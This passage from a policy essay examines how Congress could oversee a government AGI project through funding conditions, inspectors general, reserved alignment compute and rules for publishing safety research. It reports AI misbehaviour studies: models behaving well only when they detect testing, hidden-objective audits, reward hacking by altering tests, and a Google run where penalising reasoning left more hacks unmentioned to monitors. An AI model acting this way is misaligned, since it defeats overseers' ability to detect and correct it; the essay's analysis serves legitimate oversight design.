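Secret funding continued after the war, and not only in the United States. British ministers from both main parties spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, before Parliament learned of it in 1980. American law still lets the defence secretary restrict reports on the most sensitive military programmes to the chairs and senior minority members of a few committees. If the Pentagon ran an AGI project, it could probably use the same rule.

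The US president normally briefs the two congressional intelligence committees on covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit this briefing to eight congressional leaders, who usually cannot discuss what they hear with colleagues or staff. After a similarly restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly judge the programme without advice from his staff. A legislator briefed under such restrictions on an AGI system's test results would be in much the same position.

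The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a member could use a debate to reveal a danger. But colleagues might punish that member, and the executive might stop sharing secrets with the committee.

The intelligence committees have had the Joint Committee's "fully and currently informed" wording since the 1970s, but the 9/11 Commission called their oversight "dysfunctional" in 2004. POGO, a watchdog group, notes a common argument that the committees already have the tools they need but do not use them. Copying that wording into an AGI law would therefore achieve little unless the committee overseeing the project also had staff, regular control over funding, and members willing to use both.

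### The tools Congress has

An authorization that expires every year would force the project to defend its plans to Congress. But Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorizations have lapsed, so the law should prohibit starting large training runs during a lapse. It should still allow spending on security and monitoring, because otherwise the people guarding the model weights would be sent home.

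Congress can also hold back money until it receives a report or certification. The defence act for 2026 held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave two committees unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. This works best when the money matters to the official who has the information. But too many such demands would bury the important ones. By one estimate, a single 2004 spending law for homeland security added 60 reporting requirements.

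The Senate has the most leverage over a nominee before the confirmation vote, when the nominee still needs its approval, as McCone did. Senators could ask a future project director to promise publicly never to start a run over the safety authority's objection. The director could later break that promise, and a president can sometimes avoid the hearing by appointing an acting director.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. If an official refuses, Congress can sue or ask federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, to bring charges. When a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in 2019, the dispute delayed his testimony for more than two years, a period in which an AGI project could train several new models.

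The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine how the project spends money and whether it follows its own rules. In 2021, the GAO reviewed Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid-19 vaccine programme. But the GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A law creating an AGI project would need to remove that exception, or the president could use it to keep auditors out.

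### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside federal departments and report to both the department's head and Congress. They can see the department's records, subpoena documents and receive complaints from staff. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it. The inspector general's twice-yearly reports to Congress would become public within 60 days, without the parts that could harm national security. The defence secretary can stop an investigation on security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress.

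Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or the existing inspectors general have enough technical knowledge of AI, and suggests a special inspector general for the project. Congress has created such posts before, for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue of 2008. The new office would check that staff follow the safety rules and try to show where the rules fail. For instance, a model might behave well in every test because it recognizes when someone is testing it. An ordinary auditor could confirm that the tests took place, but would probably miss this problem.

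A special inspector general would be easy to fire. On 24 January 2025 the White House sent brief emails firing about 17 inspectors general, citing "changing priorities". Those fired included the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy Departments, the two departments most likely to host an AGI project. Eight of the officials brought the case described above, in which a judge found the firings illegal but did not reverse them.

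Congress could protect the post the same way as seats on the safety authority's board, by barring new training runs whenever the post has been empty for more than 30 days.

### Why Congress cannot simply veto a training run

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot give a committee, or one house, the power to cancel a planned run. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. The immigration service let him remain, but the House of Representatives used a power in immigration law to overturn that decision by itself. The court held by seven votes to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president for signature. The Joint Committee's old power to block the commission's plans would therefore be unconstitutional today.

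One lawful substitute is to require the project to report its plan and wait, so that Congress has time to pass a law blocking the plan. Presidents will usually veto such a law. In 2019 both houses voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and its partners, but Trump vetoed the measures and the sales went ahead. To override a veto, opponents of a training run would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

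A much stronger rule would ban large runs in advance and require a new law to approve each one. Either house could then stop a run by not approving it, and the president could not veto that refusal. A March 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez takes this approach. It would ban new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that expressly ends the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The drawback is that 41 senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. A president would be more likely to accept the rule if the law guaranteed a simple-majority vote within, say, ten days of each request.

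Committees also have informal influence through the instructions they write into the reports that accompany spending bills. Agencies often follow these instructions because they will need money again next year. An AGI project that expects to finish before the next budget would have less reason to comply.

### A clause for the next training run

Congress is more likely to accept a reporting condition than to demand a vote on every run. A first draft might read:

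> No money in this act may pay for a training run above the set size until 30 days after the project's director sends the intelligence committees a report on the safety of the previous model.

Officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have several ways around it.

| Evasion | Wording that would make it harder |
|---|---|
| Use money from another act, or let a contractor pay for the run and buy the model afterwards | Cover money from "any act", and forbid the project to buy or use a model whose training broke the rule |
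| Start a run just under the limit and extend it later | Count all the computation behind the model, including any earlier model it builds on |
| Send a single vague page | List the required test results, and start the 30 days only when the safety authority certifies that the report is complete |
| Send the report as Congress leaves for its August break | Count only days on which both houses meet |
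| Show the report to the committees' leaders alone | Give every committee member and their cleared staff the right to read it |
| Claim a national security exception | Include no exception, or one that only shortens the wait |

These fixes have drawbacks. If both houses meet three days a week, 30 meeting days take ten weeks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went from first reaching the internet to breaking into Hugging Face in less than seven weeks, so a lot can happen between a report and a decision. The project's supporters would also complain about the delay, so a ten-day wait might be easier to keep in the law.

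Even the improved clause only requires the project to inform Congress. The run could still begin on the thirty-first day even if the report described an alarming failure. Congress could give the report some force by adding that the funds remain unavailable unless the safety authority has approved the run.

### What Congress had before it in 2026

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in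 prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. The bill might therefore forbid a government AGI project, but only if it applies to the government. According to the sponsors' summary, no "person or entity" may build such a system, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a law excludes the federal government. If Congress wants to bind federal agencies, it should name them explicitly.

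The proposed department would also be a weak check on a president's own project. A cabinet secretary whom the president could fire at any time would run the department, and its expert board would only advise.

Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support in the next Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the existing bill never defines that term. The bill instead bans any system with the capacity to automate AI research, which its sponsors say today's models can do. It covers internal use as well as public release, which matters for a project that might never release anything.

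Other bills leave that gap open. The text of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill before the U.S. Senate would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an untested system "in interstate or foreign commerce". The fine would probably not apply to a secret model that the government used only for its own research. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would produce only voluntary guidelines.

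The executive branch has been acting without waiting for Congress. ARI notes that in June the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model, although no statute required the company to get permission.

### Clearances, staff and time

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive decides who may see its most closely held secrets. A committee could therefore have the right to read a safety case but have nobody available to explain it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that even the executive lacks usable clearance and data-sharing arrangements for using its own classified expertise in AI testing. In 1995, Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent technical advice. GAO has since built up a science team, but that team covers many other subjects.

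The shortage of staff is the easiest of these to fix. An AGI committee could hire perhaps 20 specialists, as the Joint Committee did, and station some of them at the project with the same access as the safety authority's examiners. It would have to compete with AI companies for those people, and the law would need to guarantee their clearances so that the project could not exclude specialists who criticize it.

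Timing is a harder problem. Congress works on a yearly budget and takes long breaks, while a project could discover a dangerous ability and its leaders could want to use it within days. Khan describes a related weakness in OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, under which companies could release a model if the government's testers missed a deadline. A legislature short of time would likewise end up approving almost everything if its silence counted as approval.

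Congress has reason to set the risk limits in advance and leave the weekly decisions to the safety authority. It could save its votes for rare steps, such as a training run ten times larger than any before. Between votes, Congress could require the project to tell the committee within 48 hours about any halt, escape attempt or overruled objection. Members could then call a hearing before the project restarts, provided the committee's staff can tell them which incidents are serious.

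## Reserved money and compute for alignment research

Congress could fund the project on the condition that it ring-fence a minimum share of its money and compute for alignment research, so that nobody could use that share for anything else. If a fifth of the compute were ring-fenced, the director could not take the alignment team's chips to finish a late training run. This condition is meant to protect research with long-term benefits from managers who face immediate deadlines.

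### What a project can reserve

A legislature can reserve money, compute, staff posts or access to the strongest model for alignment research. Money is the easiest to reserve and probably the least useful by itself. If the project controlled most of the country's advanced chips, a well-funded alignment team outside it would find little computing time to buy, and it could not buy access to the project's secret model.

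*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) showed how much access to a model matters. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, failed. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in 2023 that few researchers could study large models without restrictions, and that even fewer had the compute to test them thoroughly. Its proposed government data centres would have given outside scientists a place to run such tests.

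Reserved posts help if the project wants to try several approaches at once. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will work. But managers can lend people to other teams when a deadline approaches, so the rule should count staff by the team they actually work on.

### What people ask for and what laboratories spend

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known proposal, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third share covers much more than alignment, including work on bias and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so a military project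 could spend a good part of it on cyber defence that it wanted anyway.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a minimum for alignment research set as a share of a company's total compute. The share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it, and rise to perhaps 25 per cent once the rules were working.

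Actual spending appears to be much lower. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Safety work's share would be about $600 million if all of that had gone on research, but the real figure must be lower because much of the compute serves customers.

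Governments spend far less on AI safety than private investors spend on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with about £15 million in July 2025. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal for state-funded safety firms, puts public and philanthropic spending on AI safety between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is a rough guess, but even if it were several times too low, the total would be a small fraction of the $109.1 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024.

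### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years.

The company disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to that share. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter, and senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage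 blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. By August, at least eight more researchers had left the company (Fortune, 2024).

The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. It was also a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so it would shrink relative to the fast-growing company's total. If OpenAI had 100 units that year and the total tripled annually, about as fast as its compute spending has grown according to You's figures, it would use 4,000 units over four years. Twenty units a year would be 2 per cent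 of that, and five units a year would be 0.5 per cent.

OpenAI's description of who would get the compute also changed. In its 2023 announcement, the company said it expected many teams to contribute, but it described superalignment as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models. In 2024 senators asked OpenAI what share of its computing it was giving to safety research, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. The company repeated its promise, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the 20 per cent as being for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. Under that description, the existing work on current models could count towards the 20 per cent.

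The team also depended on one powerful supporter. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its chips, though one said the problem had existed from the start. In a government project, if the alignment chief fell out with the director, the team would face the same problem unless its allocation was automatic.

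### The genome project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, shows that a government can reserve part of a project's budget for a specific purpose for years. The two American agencies that funded it, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their genome budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the health agency to set aside at least 5 per cent. On a project planned at $3 billion, 3 to 5 per cent is $90 million to $150 million, a large sum for a field as small as bioethics.

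The money paid for studies of how clinics should offer genetic tests, who should see the results, and whether insurers and employers were penalizing people for their genes. In 1993 a task force set up by the programme recommended that insurers stop using genetic information to deny people health cover. Many states passed laws on the subject, and in 2008, 15 years after the recommendation, Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. The programme's research helped make the case for that law.

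Critics complained that the programme had no power over decisions. A House committee concluded in 1992 that it had no reliable way to turn its findings into policy. Most of the money went to academics, who published their results and had no further role. The programme's advisory group got its budget from the genome officials it was meant to advise, and its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its independence. The programme's weakness did limited harm because reading a genome is not dangerous in itself, and legislators had time to deal with the misuse of genetic data. Alignment researchers might find that the next training run would itself be dangerous. Their reserved money and compute should therefore come with the right to put findings directly to the safety authority before each checkpoint.

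### How 20 units can mean 8

Suppose the project uses 100 units of compute a year and its director agrees to spend 20 of them on alignment. The project would have spent 12 of those 20 anyway on making models follow instructions and stop inventing facts, because no agency wants an unreliable model. The condition therefore adds only 8 units, although the project's records show 20.

The table compares three ways of writing the condition, assuming that the project previously did no alignment work beyond those 12 units.

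| Wording | Units added | How the project could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 units on alignment | 8 | Relabel work it already does |
| At least 20 units more than last year | 20 | Cut alignment work in the year before the count starts |
| At least 20 units, excluding work on the reliability of current models | 20 | Describe reliability work as preparation for future models |

The second wording requires a record of past spending that the project did not create specifically for the negotiation. The third requires someone to enforce the boundary, but it would still work in later years if the project had grown tenfold and last year's figure had become meaningless.

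Officials will want to know how much the condition slows them down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of AI research in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In the example, adding 8 units for alignment cuts the compute for everything else from 88 to 80. With the same researchers, the other work would go about 4 per cent slower. Adding a full 20 units would slow it by about 11 per cent. The formula is a rough approximation, but if it is about right, even the stricter condition would delay a project by weeks per year, which a government might accept.

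### Deciding what counts

The boundary between alignment and capabilities research is hard to enforce because the same research can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers the raters prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop this method, which also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

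*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, a project could not claim credit for human feedback, but it would also get no credit for some research that safety needs. AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so that competitors would share any gain in capability. A classified project could not easily do this. Alternatively, the group would have auditors estimate how much the safety work has advanced the company's own models and adjust the minimum accordingly.

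Safety research could advance capability substantially. When AI Futures Project modelled its plan, it gave capability research 5 per cent of compute and safety research 25 per cent. It assumed that the safety work would advance capability as much as giving capability research another 5 per cent of compute, which would double the effective amount of capability research.

Monitoring is another disputed category. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute its work requires (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a project monitored everything at that rate, monitoring would use 20 units of compute for every 100 of other work, or about 17 per cent of the total. If monitoring counted towards a 20 per cent target, the project could meet most of the target without doing any research. Monitoring is essential, but it belongs in a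 separate budget because it is a running cost.

A usable definition of alignment research might cover research into whether systems more capable than their overseers do what those overseers intend, and then list examples. One example, from the Superalignment plan, could be deliberately training misaligned models to check that the researchers' methods detect them. An agency that only wanted a working product would have little reason to fund this work.

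### Priority for chips, and checking the logs

If a safety team's 20 per cent share of compute is a quarterly average, the team could get 5 per cent for ten weeks and 70 per cent for the last three, after managers had decided what to do with the new model. The team might also be given old chips, or hours when any larger job can interrupt its experiments. The condition should therefore set the share week by week, include the newest chips, and forbid other teams to interrupt safety jobs.

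Data centres already record much of what an auditor would need to check this. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the model, and the code or data involved. AI tools and human reviewers would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects picked at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would check the results.

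If 12 of every 20 reserved units went to mislabelled work, about 18 projects in a sample of 30 would be suspect. If only 5 per cent of the reserved compute were mislabelled, the sample would still have about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one such project. However, the auditor would have to recognize it from descriptions supplied by the people who chose the label.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, an auditor could not confirm a 5 per cent reserve at all, but could be confident that a reported 25 per cent was at least 19 per cent. They also worry about work done on computers outside the log. A state project could easily run jobs in another agency's data centre, so the logging rule would have to cover every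 government machine that the project uses.

Secrecy limits what any auditor can tell the public. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its figures for how it divides its compute, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A government would have stronger reasons to redact evidence, so the safety authority's own examiners, who would have clearances, are better placed to read the logs than a private firm writing for the public.

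### A fixed share or a link to progress

A fixed share is simple, and the project can plan around it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that must choose its share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the model, committing early does little harm unless the safety work also advances capability. The model also shows that reserving compute delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. A secret state project would have few customers, so most of its reserved compute would come from capability research and cause delay.

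A project can spend a fixed share of its money and compute on alignment research and still learn nothing. A fixed share also doesn't adjust as the work becomes more dangerous. AI Futures Project points out that if capability research is held to a constant share of compute, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, although it would be worth more later.

The alternative is to tie each increase in capability spending to progress in safety. The think tank IFP proposes such a rule for automated AI research, where crossing a risk threshold would trigger incentives to move compute and staff to other work. A state project might allow compute for capability research to double only after the alignment team passes a test like the one Marks and colleagues ran. Another team would train ten models with hidden goals, and the alignment team would have to identify at least nine.

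Such a rule gives managers a reason to fund alignment research properly, because their own next step depends on it. But ten models are too few for a reliable test, because a team that could identify only 80 per cent of hidden goals would still pass about 38 per cent of the time. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

A project with a strong safety authority already has something close to this link, because the authority can refuse the next run. It would still need to reserve a modest fixed share of money and compute for alignment research, or the team might reach the checkpoint without having had enough compute to produce any evidence. Without such an authority, a government under pressure would probably lower the pass mark, so it would be safer to demand a fixed share that an auditor can check.

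### If ideas or time are scarcer than compute

Some people doubt that extra resources would help much. Bengio and colleagues accept that some problems may need breakthroughs and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. Few people have experience in alignment research, so a sudden increase in funding could pay for a lot of mediocre work. Some experiments also have to be run in sequence, however many chips are available. The time available may be shrinking too. AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole field kept up that pace, models would take two years to reach a level that would previously have taken four. That would leave researchers only two years to solve an alignment problem that needed four years of work and had to be solved before models reached that level.

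The formula above supports the objection. If a project quadruples its alignment compute but keeps the same researchers, progress rises by a factor of only about 1.9. The formula was fitted to capability research, and alignment research may depend even more on people.

The usual reply is that AI systems can increasingly do the research themselves, so compute can supply labour as well as run experiments. If labour and compute for experiments both quadruple, progress in the formula quadruples too. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of compute. That plan is now less speculative, since Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research compute in that July week, twice as much as safety work.

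Automated researchers may help capability research more than alignment. Capability experiments can usually be scored with a test, but a person has to judge whether an alignment argument is sound, and the system that wrote it might be misaligned. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects extremely strong incentives to use these systems to build more capable models, and recommends preparing a list of safety projects for them before they arrive. The project should therefore reserve a share of its automated researchers for alignment, as well as a share of its chips. If it runs 10,000 of them and has reserved a fifth of its compute for alignment, 2,000 should be working on that list from the first day, before the board raises any limit on how fast the others may go.

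## Publishing safety research from a classified programme

If a government AGI project reserves compute for alignment research, it should make discoveries that other developers could use. Its researchers might find, for instance, that a common training method teaches models to hide what they are doing. In a classified project that finding would stay secret unless somebody decided to release it. People worried about AI safety therefore want the project to publish its safety research even if the rest of its work is classified. Their argument has three premises:

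1. Other companies and countries will build similar systems.
2. Safety findings will help them avoid a disaster.
3. Publication lets outsiders find errors in the research.

### How well the premises hold up

Others will very likely build similar systems, since Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. Chessen and Martell expect that an attempt to keep knowledge about AGI secret would fail, because the methods behind today's models have been spreading around the world since 2017. But a rival might train its models differently, and some findings would then not apply to them.

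The second premise matters only if the project wants its rivals to avoid a disaster. In 1940 physicists in the United States held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, recounts that German scientists made the same measurement and got it wrong. They switched from graphite to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. The secret was worth keeping because the physicists wanted the German reactor programme to fail. By contrast, a rival that loses control of an AGI system could harm everyone, including the country that withheld its safety research.

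Withholding safety findings can cause accidents. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad suffered a serious accident, and the Soviet authorities did not pass on its lessons to the operators of other reactors of the same design, including those at Chernobyl. Secrecy can also endanger a project's own staff. Quist mentions an alleged near-accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant during the Manhattan Project that happened because workers knew only what their own tasks required.

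A rival also has to believe what it reads. Chinese officials might suspect that an American warning was meant to slow them down. A paper that explains how to reproduce the failure on a small model would be more convincing, because they could test it themselves.

Fusion research supports the third premise. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported temperatures in their tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, that many Western scientists did not believe. A British team took laser equipment to Moscow the next year and confirmed the results, and American laboratories soon began building tokamaks. The British team could check the claim because it had access to the machine. Outsiders reading a paper about a secret AI model would lack that access, so they could check the paper's reasoning but not its data. Some checking can also happen in secret, as when the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and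 Livermore review each other's designs. The third premise therefore supports independent review, which publication only partly provides.

The argument also depends on a fourth premise, that publishing improves rivals' safety more than it speeds up their progress. This is true of some papers but not others, so the argument does not justify publishing everything labelled as safety research.

### Who decides what is secret

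The president controls most American secrets through an executive order. Under it, certain officials may classify information if they judge that its release would damage national security, and other staff apply those decisions using written guides. The order that President Barack Obama issued in 2009 barred officials from classifying information to avoid embarrassment. It also barred them from classifying basic science that was not clearly related to national security, but this would not protect research on a state AGI project, which would be clearly related.

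Nuclear secrets, by contrast, don't need an official to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and its use to generate power. Information in this category is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources. It dropped the case some months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

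The US Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (2021) keeps restricted data secret until officials decide that they can publish it "without undue risk" to defence and security. The 1946 act was stricter and allowed them to publish only what would not harm security at all. Quist notes that officials found it hard to be sure that any scientific result met that standard.

Most AI research is not restricted data, although a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might be. But Congress could create a similar category for AGI. A finding about deceptive models would then be secret as soon as a researcher wrote it down, and it would stay secret unless someone acted to release it. Exempting safety research would be hard because alignment and capability research overlap. Congress faced a similar problem with the 1946 act. The first draft left basic science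 free and restricted only "related technical information", but Congress could not find a workable line between them, and the final act controlled both.

The main rule in favour of openness is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the funding agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive allows other restrictions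 only where a statute provides for them.

NSDD-189 would not make a secret laboratory's research open, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and a project that never publishes falls outside that definition. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), the university's guidance to its staff, also excludes research with limits on sharing results. A sponsor could therefore remove the protection with one clause in a contract. In 1985, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* criticised the directive and its covering memo for leaving a loophole for government control. A later president could also withdraw the directive.

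The directive's timing rule is still useful. If the project funded alignment research at universities and agreed before each grant that the work was unclassified, the researchers could publish without asking permission later.

### What governments have released before

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published the Smyth Report, an account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, thought citizens needed the facts to judge nuclear policy. General Groves wanted the report to set a clear limit on what his staff could say in public. According to Quist, Smyth and a colleague chose the material by considering whether a fact helped readers understand the project or helped American scientists, and whether competent scientists already knew it or could work it out. They also considered whether it had any real bearing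 on making bombs, or whether about 15 people in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the Manhattan Project, left out how to build a bomb, but Soviet scientists still studied it closely. The first printing included a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. The next edition omitted it, and Soviet readers noticed. An AGI project that released a paper and later cut a paragraph from it would likewise draw rivals' attention to that paragraph.

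Research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce electricity, became public more slowly. In 1955 the government would confirm only its interest and the locations of the work, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001). The United States and Britain announced in August 1957 that they would declassify the whole subject, and in January 1958 they approved a joint guide for doing so. That September, American, British and Soviet scientists presented their work at a conference in Geneva. Fusion power had turned out to be much harder than expected, and none of the three countries was close to a working reactor. A Soviet physicist had also already described his country's research in a lecture in England. The design of hydrogen bombs stayed secret. Governments could separate the two subjects because a machine that confines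 hot gas with magnets is very different from a bomb. Separating safe from dangerous research on the same AI model would be much harder.

The closest precedent is the locks on American nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records that President John F. Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy them for all the American weapons in NATO commands. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or someone mentally ill might try to fire one.

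An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war too, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use similar locks. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly to inform the Soviets. The United States seems to have disclosed only the idea and its purpose, although people sometimes say it gave its rival the technology. It kept secret the codes and circuit designs, which might have helped someone defeat the locks. It is unclear how much the speech influenced Soviet engineers.

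### Sorting alignment research by what it reveals

The same division between an idea and its details can be applied to alignment research.

| Type of research | What it could give away | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods, such as a test for hidden goals | How to train a model to pass the test | Publish the method and keep the test questions secret |
| Failure reports | A weakness that attackers could use | Publish once there is a fix, or after a set time |
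| Training techniques | Ways to make models more capable as well as safer | Decide case by case |
| Details of a particular model, such as its weights or the gaps in its monitoring | The model itself, or how to attack it | Keep secret, but show to inspectors with clearances |

A failure report from Google shows how this might work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning, which developers monitor for signs of misconduct. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the tests so that its faulty program passes.

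The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, so anyone who judged the model by its words would have concluded that it was improving. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the measures are comparable, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

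This is useful to any developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning, and it reveals very little. The run was small and not part of any product, and the published figures contain no weights, training data or design details. Four days later, an outsider, Cheng (2026), discussed it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* alongside evidence that an earlier Google model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when that model was released, because the test for it did not exist yet.

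A classified project would probably not have released the finding unless a rule required it to. Its report would have admitted a mistake, discussed the state's own training methods and described a blind spot in its monitoring. An official could get into trouble for approving the release but not for refusing it. Google also had customers to reassure, which gave it a reason to publish that a classified project would lack.

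In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission decided whether to release information outside a few fixed categories by asking whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. For safety research from a single state project, this test would favour secrecy, because the project already knows its own findings and publication would mostly help others. A better test is whether release makes a catastrophe less likely anywhere, including in the rival's laboratory.

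### Workable forms of release

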